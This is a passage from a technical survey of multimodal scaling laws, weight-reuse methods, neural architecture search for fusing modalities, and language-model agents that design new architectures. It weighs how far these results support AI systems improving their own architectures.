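L(N, Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = ½ [L(N, Dᵢ) + L(N, Dⱼ)] − Cᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼ / N^αᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ / (Dᵢ + Dⱼ)^βᵢⱼ

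The first term is the average loss of two separate models. Cᵢⱼ is the largest possible reduction in loss from information the modalities share. The last two terms are the increase in loss from competition for limited weights and training, and they shrink as the model and the data grow. When Cᵢⱼ exceeds their sum, the joint model does better than separate ones.

For speech and text, the formula predicted this crossover at about 28 billion weights and 45 billion tokens. The team then trained a model with 30 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, and it outperformed separate speech and text models. The model was more than four times larger than any used to fit the formula, so the result tested a real prediction, though for only one pair of modalities.

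Later results on images and text differ. Tong and colleagues trained a model on 520 billion tokens of text and about as many of video and other data, and compared it with one trained on the text alone. Adding video did not raise perplexity on ordinary web text, and may have lowered it slightly. Adding captioned images did raise it. They attribute the increase to the captions, because the captions that differed most from ordinary web text raised perplexity the most. On a separate collection of notes, every multimodal mixture did slightly worse than text alone.

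They also found that adding text to a fixed amount of image data improved the generated images. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images plus 80 billion of text, video or captioned images answered such questions better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of those questions alone. In another experiment, the model had to predict what a robot would see after a movement. It did nearly as well when navigation data made up 1% of its training as when it made up much more, so most of that ability came from general training.

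Khandelwal and colleagues found more interference. Their law, fitted to 268 training runs, has a separate number for each direction of influence. If no data are repeated, the effective amount of data for modality m is

D_eff = D_m · exp(Σ v_{k→m} · h_k)

where h_k is the share of modality k in the mixture, and v_{k→m} is positive if k helps m and negative if it hurts. From images to text, v was −0.558. In a mixture of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, images make up 9.1%, so the effective amount of text falls by a factor of exp(−0.558 × 0.091) = 0.95. The images cancel out about 50 billion tokens of text. Images hurt sound more (−0.795), while sound had no reliable effect on either of the others.

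Modalities also compete for weights in this law. A modality that makes up a tenth of the training data can use about 66% of the model's effective size if it is text, 47% if it is images and 19% if it is sound. Adding sound to a text model may therefore do little harm to its performance on text, but its performance on sound will be poor unless the model is large.

Much of the disagreement about how visual data affect text probably comes from the choice of data. Khandelwal and colleagues used image-caption pairs, which Tong and colleagues also found harmful to text, and did not include video on its own. The effect of text on images depends on the task. When Khandelwal and colleagues fitted image understanding and generation separately, text helped understanding (+0.400) and hurt generation (−0.716). The two teams therefore agree about understanding but still disagree about generation. One team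 used discrete tokens and the other removed noise from semantic vectors, so the image format may well be responsible.

Some things can only be learned from examples that contain both modalities. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) gave small networks four digits as a picture and four as a recording. One task was to add the last digit of each and give the final digit of the sum, which is impossible from either source alone. Extra unpaired pictures and recordings never helped with this task. Paired examples reduced errors only once there were about 2,900 of them and the network had seen pairs about 40,000 times, counting repeats. If larger models behave the same way, a research agent could easily abandon a good multimodal design because a small-scale trial stopped below these thresholds.

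So modalities tend to help each other when the model is large enough, the text that comes with the images resembles the text the model needs to be good at, and some examples require both text and images. If a system starts from an existing text model, the proportion of text in further training also matters. Khandelwal and colleagues continued training a text model with 8.3 billion weights on 50 billion tokens. The text loss ended up close to the law's prediction when 80% of these tokens were text, but it jumped and did not settle when only 20% were.

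### Carrying old abilities into a new architecture

The old weights usually don't fit every part of a new architecture. Training everything again takes a lot of compute (Llama 3 trained on over 15 trillion tokens), so researchers have looked for ways to reuse what the old model learned.

The safest method is to copy weights. In *LlamaFusion*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2024) turned Llama 3, a text model with 8 billion weights, into a mixture of transformers that they later called LMFusion. They froze the text weights, which kept the model's text scores identical to Llama 3's, and made a second copy of the weights for images. They trained only this copy and the parts that convert images in and out, using a noise-removal task. Starting from text weights helps the image side learn, presumably because much of what a layer does to a sequence is useful for both text and images. LMFusion scored 20%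 higher on image understanding than Transfusion, an earlier model trained on the same tasks from random weights, while using half the computation.

In the experiments, only separate weights gave good results on both text and images. Training Llama 3 on both with shared weights lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by 15% at first, and the score stayed 7% below the original. Updating the old weights ten times more slowly reduced the drop to 2%, but the model learned less about images. Freezing the shared weights preserved its text performance but left it poor at images. *X-Fusion* (2025) uses a similar design, with a frozen text block and a trainable image block in every layer.

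Shi and colleagues also added image generation to LLaVA-NeXT, which could already answer questions about images. They froze the model and trained a new set of image weights beside it. *The Multimodal Mind* proposes repeating this step for each new modality but reports no experiments. Its sequence starts with understanding, then adds images, then video and sound, and finally physical action, with all earlier weights frozen each time. Each new modality would add a full set of weights to store, but the computation per token would stay about the same.

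Another method is to replace some of a model's layers and retrain it briefly. In *Jet-Nemotron*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small text model, and replaced most of its attention layers with linear attention. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so long sequences take much less compute. They kept the small networks between the attention layers, where they expected most of the useful weights to carry over, and froze them while searching for the best arrangement.

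The replacement layers learned by distillation, in which a new network (the student) trains to reproduce the outputs or internal vectors of an old one (the teacher). For a model's outputs, a common measure of the difference is

Σ p_old(w) · log [p_old(w) / p_new(w)], summed over every token w in the vocabulary

The distillation loss is zero when the teacher and student give every next token the same probability. The teacher's probabilities give the student much more information than the single correct token would. Distillation can preserve old abilities, but a teacher that has never processed images cannot provide targets for them, so the new modality still needs its own data.

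Gu and colleagues trained the new layers this way on 50 billion tokens, then the whole model on another 350 billion. The finished model generated text 12 times as fast as Qwen2.5-1.5B from a long input. It also scored higher on general knowledge (60.8 against 59.5 on the MMLU benchmark), mathematics (49.6 against 38.4) and programming (59.5 against 52.0). Since the second stage included extra mathematics and code, the gains can't all be due to the architecture. But the results do establish that a model can lose most of its attention layers and keep its abilities.

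The search also showed that only two attention layers were critical for MMLU, and two or three for finding facts in a long text, but they were not the same layers. A system that tested only one skill before replacing layers could destroy another without the test detecting it.

Gu and colleagues worked only with text, but attention that takes less compute would matter most for video, which needs many tokens. They also suggest using the method to screen designs with little compute, because a design that fails inside an old model is unlikely to succeed in full training. However, this screening favours designs that suit weights trained for the old architecture, so a research agent relying on it might never find a design that needs to be trained from scratch.

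*Super Apriel* (2026) trains many possible replacement layers at once. Each new layer starts from the teacher's attention weights and learns from the frozen teacher, and a search then determines which kind of layer to use in each position. The paper notes a known weakness of this approach: designs may rank differently inside the combined network than when trained separately.

| Method | What the new model keeps | What it must learn | Training |
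|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights (Shi and colleagues) | All text weights, unchanged | Image weights, starting from a copy | Half the computation of a comparable model from scratch |
| Replacing layers (Gu and colleagues) | A few attention layers and the small networks, as a starting point | Most attention layers; all weights then adjust | 400 billion tokens |
| Starting again (Tong and colleagues) | Only a ready-made image encoder | The whole transformer | About 1 trillion tokens in the larger data experiments |

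### Extension or replacement?

Suppose a research agent designs a new architecture and its developers train every weight from random values. The new model handles text as well as the agent's base model did, and it also handles video. But it contains none of the base model's weights, so it is hard to say in what sense the base model has gained anything.

A new model extends an old one only if the old model contributed to the new one's abilities. Users and researchers care about what a model can do, but if abilities were the only criterion, any better model from any company would count as an extension. A reasonable test is how much more training the new model would have needed without the old one.

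Shukor and colleagues made nearly this comparison. They trained one multimodal model from random weights and another from a text model with 1 billion weights that had already seen over 2 trillion tokens. The model trained from random weights caught up on image captions within 100 billion tokens, but needed up to 1 trillion to catch up on text and on documents that mix text with images. Starting from the text model therefore helped a great deal with language but little with captions, and the benefit shrank as training went on. A model that starts from old weights but trains for long enough may end up gaining almost nothing from them.

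The team concluded that starting from scratch could be more efficient, because training the text model on 2 trillion tokens also costs money. That reasoning holds for a company with no model yet, but a self-improving system has already trained its base model, so inheriting the weights saves it up to 1 trillion tokens on each rebuild. If the saving were similar for much larger models, which nobody has shown, it would be a small part of a training run of 15 trillion tokens.

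By this test, LMFusion is an extension, since Llama 3 is still inside it and answers text questions exactly as before. Flamingo is an even simpler case, because Alayrac and colleagues left the original language model's layers in place. Jet-Nemotron is an extension that has drifted from its original model, as its second stage could change any weight. The model with all-new weights is a replacement, unless it acquired abilities from the old one through distillation or by training on data the old one wrote.

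Replacing the base model can still be part of recursive self-improvement. Good's argument requires only that a machine can design a better machine, and the two don't have to share weights. But a replacement makes each round slower and more expensive, because developers have to do a full training run and retest every old ability. That weakens the claim that extending a base model would speed up later improvements.

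Exact inheritance has the opposite drawback. Because its text weights are frozen, the new model is no better than its parent at text-only research. To make it better, its developers would have to unfreeze those weights and risk the model forgetting what it had learned.

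## Searching for ways to combine modalities

In nearly all the systems described so far, people decided where and how to join the modalities. In neural architecture search (NAS), an algorithm makes some of those decisions by trying out designs. Researchers have applied NAS to multimodal networks since 2019, so it provides some of the oldest evidence on whether AI can design multimodal architectures.

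*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides architecture search into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the algorithm can choose from. The search method determines which to try next. The evaluation estimates how well each candidate works, often from a shortened training run.

The objective has two levels:

minimise L_val(θ*(α), α) over α, where θ*(α) is the θ that minimises L_train(θ, α)

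As before, α is the architecture and θ is its weights. L_train is the error on the training examples, and L_val is the error on examples held back from training. The inner level finds the best weights for one architecture, and the outer level compares architectures. The comparison needs held-back examples because a bigger network can fit its training examples better just by memorising their quirks. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (Shukla, Sinha and Hamid, 2026) illustrates this with a small synthetic dataset.

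Taken literally, the objective requires a full training run for every candidate. Elsken and colleagues describe a 2017 search that used 800 GPUs for three to four weeks. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, cut the cost of a search to a few GPU-days by putting all the candidate operations into one large network and mixing their outputs:

output = Σ p_o · o(x), where p_o = exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α_o′)

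Each operation o has a real number α_o that sets its share of the mixture, p_o, and gradient descent can adjust α_o just as it adjusts the weights. The algorithm alternates between changing the weights to reduce the training loss and changing the shares to reduce the validation loss. At the end, it keeps the operations with the largest shares and trains the resulting network from scratch. No candidate gets its own fully trained weights during the search, so the comparison between candidates is only approximate.

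### Counting the designs

Suppose one network processes video, another processes recorded body positions, and each has four layers. A join takes the output of one layer from each network, combines the two and applies one of three simple functions. That gives 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 possible joins. If a design has several joins in a row, each also taking in the previous join's result, the number of possible designs is the product of the number of options for each join.

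| Joins | Possible designs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48 |
| 2 | 48² = 2,304 |
| 3 | 48³ = 110,592 |
| 4 | 48⁴ = 5,308,416 |

The Basque vision model described earlier cost about $400 to train. At that price, testing all the designs with four joins would cost $2.1 billion. A third network with four layers would raise the number of designs to 192⁴, or about 1.4 billion. These counts assume that the layers inside each network stay unchanged, and a search that also redesigned those layers would include far more designs.

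### Searching over joins, networks and operations

*MFAS* (Pérez-Rúa, Vielzeuf and colleagues, 2019) searched this space of 5.3 million designs. Its algorithm began with designs that had a single join and used their results to train a small network that predicts a design's accuracy from its description. It then added another join, used the predictions to pick promising candidates, trained those for two passes through the data and updated the predictor. It chose more randomly at first, because the predictor had learned from so few designs. The video and body-position networks were already trained and stayed frozen during the search, so only the joins needed training.

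The task was to recognise 60 activities, such as drinking or falling down. The best design the search found scored 90.04%, compared with 89.36% for the best human design and 85.24% for body positions alone. A simple hand-made combination of the two networks reached 88.60%, so most of the improvement over body positions alone came from using both modalities.

Xu, So and Dai (2021), in *MUFASA*, searched each modality's own network as well. Their algorithm designs a network g for each modality and another, h, that combines them:

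f(x) = h(g₁(x₁), g₂(x₂), g₃(x₃))

The data were hospital records, where x₁ stands for codes for diagnoses and treatments, x₂ for measurements such as blood pressure, and x₃ for clinical notes. The search space contained 1.76 × 10²³ designs. The search imitated evolution, starting from a standard transformer and keeping a population of 100 designs. At each step it drew 30 at random, copied the best with random changes and trained the copy, then drew another 30 and removed the worst. Each search trained 5,000 designs.

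The winning design put the correct diagnosis among its top five guesses for 90.75% of hospital stays, compared with 87.56% for the best ordinary transformer and 88.41% for a search that treated all the data as one modality. When Xu and colleagues retrained the winning design with each kind of data sent through a network meant for another kind, the score fell to 88.29%, so the separate networks were well matched to their data.

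Where the modalities were combined also mattered. Combining them at a middle layer of an ordinary transformer instead of at the input raised its score from 83.40% to 87.56%. Shukor and colleagues found almost no difference between the two in much larger models trained on images and text. Searching for the best place to combine modalities may therefore help mainly when data are scarce or the modalities have little in common.

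*BM-NAS* (Yin, Huang and Zhang, 2021) went back to ready-made networks for each modality, but let the algorithm choose how to join layers as well as which layers to join. The algorithm had five options: add two vectors, concatenate them and apply a linear layer, use attention, scale one vector by the other, or drop the step. It made both choices with the mixing method from DARTS. BM-NAS scored 90.48% on the activity task, compared with 89.50% for MFAS when Yin and colleagues re-ran it, and the search took 38.6 GPU-hours instead of 603.64.

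The BM-NAS tests also give some reasons for doubt. Concatenating the last layers of the two networks, perhaps the most obvious design, scored 89.49%, practically the same as MFAS. People still had to set the number of joins, the number of steps in each and the size of the vectors. Across four combinations of these settings, BM-NAS scored between 88.30% and 90.48%, a wider range than its lead over MFAS.

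*Harmonic-NAS* (Ghebriout, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2023) combined the two approaches, using evolution for the single-modality networks and mixing for the joins between them. A design's score also included its speed and energy use on small devices.

### Unlabelled data and a language model

MFAS, MUFASA and BM-NAS all needed labelled examples to compare designs, and for unusual kinds of data there may be very few. In *Self-supervised Neural Architecture Search for Multimodal Deep Neural Networks*, Suzuki and Ono (2025) searched the BM-NAS space using unlabelled film posters and plot summaries. They made two altered versions of each film's data, for example by cropping the poster and hiding some words of the summary. The network had to give both versions similar vectors, and give other films different ones. They searched for the architecture that did this best, and used labels only afterwards,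 to train the chosen network to name each film's genres.

The resulting design scored 62.46 on genre classification, compared with 62.50 for MFAS and 62.92 for BM-NAS. When 30% or fewer of the films had labels, the new method beat BM-NAS. With few labels, BM-NAS often chose designs that did not use the plot summary. Suzuki and Ono also used the unlabelled films to train the weights in that comparison, so a better architecture may not explain the whole difference. Still, a system could use this method to compare designs for adding an unfamiliar sensor before anyone had labelled the sensor's data.

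A language model can also serve as the search method. In *LLM-Driven Composite Neural Architecture Search for Multi-Source RL State Encoding*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4.0 to search a space of about 26 million designs for a model that controls automated vehicles in simulated traffic. They gave Claude an expert's design, the permitted options and the results so far, and asked it for new designs. Their software trained each one and returned its scores, along with estimates of how much information each encoder preserved. After 50 trials, the best design produced faster traffic than the expert's design. It also beat the best designs that three conventional search methods and an earlier language-model method found in the same number of trials. Leaving out the estimates for individual encoders made the results worse.

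The paper also defines a space of about 19 million designs in which the language model would choose an image encoder, a text encoder and the network that joins them, but Yu and colleagues report no results for it and list tasks with images and text as future work. The traffic inputs were all numbers, such as speeds and densities. The experiment supports the idea that a language model can search over several encoders at once, but it doesn't test this on images or text. The search also couldn't improve Claude, because its target was a small traffic controller. Training and testing the candidates took over 97% of the time, so a language model helps mainly if it needs fewer trials.

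### The case for random search

The usual objection to early NAS is that people had already built good designs into the search space, so almost any search method would have done well. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested this by drawing designs at random and stopping unpromising training runs early. Their best design had an error rate of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method. The two were also nearly equal on a language task, though DARTS still did better than both.

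In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight search methods with the average random design on five image datasets, an easier baseline than the best of many random designs. The searched designs still did worse in 13 of the 40 comparisons. Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random designs from the space that DARTS uses, which all scored between 96.18% and 97.56% on CIFAR-10. Replacing the operations in that space with deliberately poor ones shifted scores by only 0.18 points, while changing the training recipe shifted them by more than 3. The largest gain from any search method on this dataset was 0.69 points. They concluded that the hand-designed layout around the searched parts mattered more than the parts themselves.

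Rankings are also unreliable when designs are this close together. The team trained 32 designs twice, changing only the random starting point, and the correlation between the two rankings was just 0.48. If a research agent picked the winner of a single round of small-scale trials in such a space, its choice would depend partly on chance.

Some simple probability explains why random search can do so well. If an algorithm draws k designs at random, the chance that at least one is among the best fraction p of the space is

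1 − (1 − p)^k

With 250 random draws, the chance of getting at least one design from the top 1% is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%, whether the space holds a thousand designs or 10⁴³. Random search is therefore hard to beat when the top 1% of designs are nearly as good as the best one, but it does worse when excellent designs are rarer.

Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) replied to the objection in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* by using a larger, less carefully tuned search space. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet, a large image dataset. All the random designs ran at about the same speed as the searched ones.

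| Designs in the space | Average random design | Best of 250 random designs | Search | Design from earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 10²¹ | 74.1 | 75.6 | 76.3 | 76.2 |
| about 10²⁸ | 72.1 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| about 10⁴³ | 71.7 | 74.9 | 76.6 | 76.5 |

Search's lead over random choice grew from 0.7 to 1.7 points, even though training 250 random designs took roughly ten times as much compute as one search. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) also found room for improvement over random choice. In a benchmark space where the best design was known, random search over 2,000 designs reached 93.66% on average, half a point below the best.

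So search does work when the space is large and varied. But as the last column of the table shows, it beat existing designs by only about 0.1 points, so it mostly matched their quality.

Multimodal searches show the same pattern. Yin and colleagues found that choosing the layers at random gave 86.35% on the activity task, about 4 points below BM-NAS, but the random figure was an average over five designs. Pérez-Rúa and colleagues made a stricter comparison, in which MFAS and random search each tried 180 designs on a task with noisy pictures and recordings of digits. MFAS had a real but modest advantage, with its five best designs averaging 92.64% and the five best random ones averaging 92.03%.

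### Choosing and inventing

Architecture search only partly meets the premise that the AI designs the architecture. It can find combinations that people might not have tried. The best MUFASA design, for example, joined the medical codes to the other data at two different depths. But people had supplied the components and the rules for connecting them, and Elsken and colleagues warn that such human bias "may prevent finding novel architectural building blocks". In BM-NAS, the best joining operation for the activity task closely resembled "attention on attention", a module that other researchers had already published. Yin and colleagues had chosen the five operations in BM-NAS so that they could be combined into such modules.

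A fixed search space also contains a best architecture. A better search method, or a more capable language model running the search, could find that architecture sooner but could not find a better one. A system that redesigned itself only by searching such a space would eventually stop improving, as would an agent that could only follow published recipes.

In principle, a search space built from basic mathematical operations would contain an enormous variety of architectures, including many that nobody has thought of, so choosing from it would amount to inventing. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) cites an earlier search of this kind and says it required too much computation to be practical. Alternatively, a language model could write the search space, as that paper proposes, or write the architecture's code without a fixed space.

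## AI agents that write new architectures

A language model that writes an architecture as code is not limited to a list of parts chosen by people. In the usual loop, the model proposes a design and writes the program for it. Other software trains a small version and returns a score or an error message, which the model uses to write its next proposal. In the main experiments with this loop, the agents all designed text models, and in a few others they designed small classifiers. These experiments therefore test whether an AI can design architectures, but not whether it can add a modality. The agents always designed a separate network, so none of them changed its own base model.

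### A test that takes five minutes

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, released a minimal version of the loop called autoresearch in March 2026, and several later systems use it as a test bed. The agent may edit only one file, which contains the model and its training code, and every run lasts five minutes, as *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* (2026) explains. A change stays if it improves the score, and the agent discards it otherwise. That allows about 100 runs overnight. The score is the model's error on held-out text in bits per byte, which *AutoScientists* (2026) defines as

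bits per byte = total error in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

This is the average number of bits a compression program using the model's predictions would need for each byte of the text, so lower is better.

Karpathy tried the loop on nanochat, a small, already well-tuned language-model project. In two days and about 700 experiments, the agent found about 20 improvements, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The changes also worked when Karpathy increased the model's depth from 12 layers to 24. A few changed the architecture, such as by adding a missing scale factor in attention, while others corrected the optimizer's settings or the initial weights. The agent was repairing an existing design, but the repairs were useful and an expert had overlooked them.

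### From 1,773 trials to five designs

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, gave a system called ASI-ARCH a more ambitious task, which was to improve linear attention. In DeltaNet, the human design that ASI-ARCH started from, linear attention's fixed-size summary of earlier tokens is a matrix S:

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ

The vector k_t works like an address and v_t is the content to store there. S_{t−1}k_t is what the matrix currently returns for that address, so the update writes only the difference between the old content and the new. The number β_t sets how much of the difference to write.

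ASI-ARCH has three roles and a shared memory. The Researcher takes one of the ten best designs so far, four other good designs for comparison and some notes from the human literature, then writes a new design and its code. Automatic checks reject proposals that are too similar to old ones or that let the model use later tokens. The Engineer trains the design, and a debugging agent fixes crashes. The Analyzer compares the result with those of related designs and records possible explanations. The memory holds these analyses, the 50 best designs, and about 150 notes the team distilled from roughly 100 papers.

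A fitness score determines which designs the system develops further:

fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δ_loss) + σ(Δ_benchmark) + J], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The two Δ terms are the improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and test scores. J is the rating that another language model, the judge, gives the design for novelty, elegance, complexity and efficiency, on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge's instructions fix DeltaNet's rating at 0.44, so an exact copy of DeltaNet would score (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.44) / 3 = 0.48. The function σ flattens large gains, so after about 900 trials, further progress in loss and test scores barely raised the fitness, and the judge's rating had more influence. Xu and colleagues intended this, because it stops the search from optimizing a single metric, but it also means that later designs partly depend on one language model's ratings.

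| Stage | Weights per model | Training tokens | Designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trials | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 |
| Beat DeltaNet and passed the filters | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,350 |
| Trained again at a larger size | 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 |
| Beat the human baselines at that size | 340 million | 1 billion | 105 |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 |

Three quarters of the first trials beat DeltaNet, so it was probably an easy baseline at that size. The software allowed designs to take up to twice as long to train as DeltaNet, so they could gain accuracy just by using more compute.

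The best finalist, FusionGatedFIRNet, averaged 52.01% on 14 benchmarks, 0.97 points above DeltaNet. Mamba2, a strong human design, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points. The five finalists beat DeltaNet by 0.56 points on average, and the weakest by only 0.07. They also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. Every model in the final test trained on the same number of tokens. Given equal training time, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text than the finalists, which might have removed much of their lead.

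### Breeding designs unit by unit

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes Genesys, a system that evolves new architectures from five human designs, including the GPT transformer and Mamba2. It represents each design as a tree of units, such as an attention unit or a small network. Usually it replaces one unit of an existing design. In a fifth of cases it combines units from two designs, and occasionally it writes a whole new block. A proposer agent writes a plan, using a library of 297 papers, and a reviewer agent criticises the plan until it is good enough. Other agents then write the code one unit at a time, and verifier agents decide which designs to train and at what size.

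Writing a design one unit at a time, and checking each unit, takes less code than writing it all at once. Suppose a design has N units and the coder gets each one right with probability q. Writing everything at once succeeds with probability q^N, so it takes 1/q^N attempts on average. If software checks each unit and keeps the correct ones, the coder writes only N/q units on average. With N = 5 and q = 0.5, writing everything at once takes 32 attempts, or 160 units of code, while writing one unit at a time takes 10 units. The advantage is smaller when a unit passes its own check but doesn't fit the rest of the design.

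In a test on 100 proposals, Genesys produced valid code for 92%, about 86 percentage points more than a single direct prompt. Only part of this gain came from its genetic method, which writes code unit by unit. When Cheng and colleagues turned that method off but kept the automatic checker, 73% of the programs were still valid. Without the checker, only 30% were. Writing by units also made the programs longer, averaging 181 lines of code instead of 75.

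To save computation, Genesys trained up to 1,000 designs with 14 million weights and progressively fewer at larger sizes, ending with five at 350 million. It verified 1,062 new designs in all. At 350 million weights, Genesys matched the standard transformer but did not improve on it. Its best design at that size, a transformer variant called Geogate, averaged 61.81% on nine benchmarks, compared with 61.78% for the ordinary GPT design. One of those benchmarks, WNLI, has only 71 questions, so one more correct answer there would raise the average by 0.16 points, five times Geogate's lead. The other four new designs did worse than the human designs GPT, Mamba2 and RWKV7.

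### Learning from earlier trials

Genesys made nearly all its progress by building on its own earlier designs. Cheng and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the system. Over the first 300 designs, the average fitness of the population rose by 4.10% with the full system, by 2.20% when it chose which designs to build on without using experimental results, and by 0.01% when every new design had to start from one of the five human ones.

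*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with ten agents, each responsible for one aspect of training, such as architecture or data order. The task was to train the best small language model within limits on file size and time. Agents that could read the log of earlier trials found 16 improvements in 200 attempts. Agents without the log found three, the last on the 75th attempt. The log helped partly by showing agents that the best recipe was already close to the time limit. Agents without it exceeded the limit in 61.5% of trials, compared with 19.0% for agents with it.

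It also matters which earlier designs an agent builds on. Yu, Jiu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTreeNAD*, arranged designs for image classifiers in a family tree, starting with no design at all. Each design gets a value that depends on its descendants:

V(s) = average score of the best fraction τ of the family of s

Suppose one design's family has scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, while another's are all 0.6. The second family has the higher average, but the first has more potential, and averaging only the best half of each family's scores ranks it higher. A search that used the best fraction averaged 97.25% accuracy over three runs on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.71% for unrelated designs and 96.77% for always continuing from the best immediate child. The best design from a longer search had an error rate of 2.05%, lower than the published results of every older search method in the comparison.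 This comparison is weaker evidence because the older methods used other training recipes, and Yang, Esperança and Carlucci found that the recipe alone can change accuracy on this dataset by more than three points.

### What the language model adds and what search adds

In most of these systems the language model both proposes designs and chooses among them, so it is hard to tell which matters more. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* separates the two with a system called AgentNAS. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first proposes up to 160 designs for a task and keeps the best. It then divides that design into slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. A conventional evolutionary algorithm then tries up to 160 combinations. The 17 tasks were small and varied. They included classifying hand gestures from muscle signals and predicting fluid flow, and none involved producing text or images.

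The language model's best design beat the best published result on 10 of the 17 tasks before the search, and on 11 after it. When the team repeated six tasks ten times each, the search made a statistically significant improvement on three. On a task with images projected onto a sphere, for example, it lowered the average error from 47.42% to 45.21%. On the other three tasks, it made the average result slightly worse. The language model found a good design quickly but then tended to stall, and switching to search at that point sometimes helped more than asking for more designs.

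The search results also depended on which language model wrote the slots. For the fluid-flow task, Sonnet's slots all contained essentially the same kind of main layer, and the search found no improvement. Claude Opus included a different kind, which the search adopted. On a task with tiled photographs, random search in Sonnet's space reached an error of 11.28% after 160 trials, compared with 69.10% after 1,000 trials in an earlier, more general space. Smaller models sometimes wrote slots that did not work.

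The agent seems to have applied general knowledge here rather than recalled published answers. For seven of the tasks, the team hid what the data were about, and the agent identified the subject of only one, which was chess. It still had the lowest error on three of the seven.

### One discovered design, taken apart

FusionGatedFIRNet, ASI-ARCH's best finalist, is a good case for deciding whether these agents invent or recombine. "FIR" stands for finite impulse response, a type of filter from signal processing that outputs a weighted sum of recent inputs. The design combines DeltaNet's memory with other paths for local and long-range patterns. Several of its relatives divide a fixed total among the paths with a softmax, as DARTS did with its operations. FusionGatedFIRNet instead gives each path i its own gate:

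gᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ))

If two paths each have a score of 2, a softmax would give each a share of 0.5. Independent gates give each one 0.88, so the model can use both nearly in full. The design also sets retention separately for each attention head, so some heads can retain information for longer than others.

| Part | Earlier human use |
|---|---|
| Memory that writes only the difference | DeltaNet |
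| Filters over recent tokens | Signal processing, and short filters in DeltaNet itself |
| Independent gates between 0 and 1 | LSTM networks, from the 1990s |
| A retention rate for each head | RetNet, 2023 |

FusionGatedFIRNet recombines familiar parts. That is not a serious flaw in itself, since the transformer also combined attention, skip connections and normalisation methods that other researchers had published. But the transformer's designers also removed the recurrent step that most language models then relied on, and FusionGatedFIRNet makes no comparable break with earlier designs. Ning and colleagues likewise concluded that their own agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the transformer.

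A language model classified the source of each design idea across the whole ASI-ARCH search, attributing 51.7% to the human literature, 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10.1% to original thought. Among the 105 successful designs, the original share was only 6.6%. The categories are loose, and the agents mostly used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, so newer models may well be more inventive. In a short rerun, GPT-5.5 compiled the literature notes instead of the human team, and the search did about as well. People therefore no longer need to prepare the notes, though they still wrote the papers the notes are based on.

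ASI-ARCH also summarised its successful designs as general rules about gates and routing, and applied them to three other human-designed architectures. GLA improved by 2.05 points, Mamba2 by 0.35 and HGRN2 by 0.14. GLA had originally scored well below the other two, and its improved version still scored slightly below their original versions. The rules seem to have helped mostly where a design lacked features that competing designs already had.

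### How much of the gain is architectural

An agent that can edit a whole training program may improve the score without changing the architecture much. Ning and colleagues counted 157 trials about architecture among the 1,197 in their three main runs, or 13.1%. They classified trials by the label on the agent or the trial, included failures, and regard the figure as a lower bound.

Their largest gain shows why architectural improvements are hard to count. In a small language model, most layers used attention over only a short stretch of text, which required slow code on the team's GPUs. The systems agent gave every layer attention over the whole text, so all 12 could use a much faster routine. Later trials used the saved time to train on more data. The model's overall score rose from 0.1618 to 0.2241, and a small architectural addition more than 100 trials later brought it to 0.2244. The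 switch to full attention was an architectural change, but the benefit came from the extra training data that the faster code allowed.

*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) compared an agent that could change everything with one that could change only numerical settings. For ordinary text, architectural changes accounted for 81% of the total improvement of 0.030 bits per byte. For molecules written as strings of characters, the settings-only agent did better, apparently because the other agent used trials on architectural changes that didn't help.

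These results are compatible if the starting point matters. An agent that starts with a poor or unsuitable architecture can gain a lot by changing it, while one that starts with a good architecture may find more to fix elsewhere. AgentNAS supports this with its results on a task with images on a sphere. Tuning the training recipe for the agent's crude first design reduced the error from 77.32% to 68.41%, and letting the agent change the architecture as well reduced it to 45.08%. Leading foundation models start from much better architectures, so changing the architecture alone will probably help less when an agent works on its own successor.

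The scoring rules also shape what agents build. In *GitSwarm* (2026), 20 workers running GPT-6 Astra on the autoresearch task enlarged the model from 50 million to 1.7 billion weights, 93% of them in a lookup table. The rules limit training time but not size, and a lookup table adds hardly any computation per token, so this was a sensible way to improve the score. It might be less attractive in a product that has to fit on a phone. The workers also found a better way to distribute a fixed number of weights among the layers' small networks. Making these networks narrower in early layers and wider in later ones scored 0.9323 (lower is better), compared with 0.9340 for uniform networks and 0.9354 for the reverse arrangement.

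### From small trials to large models

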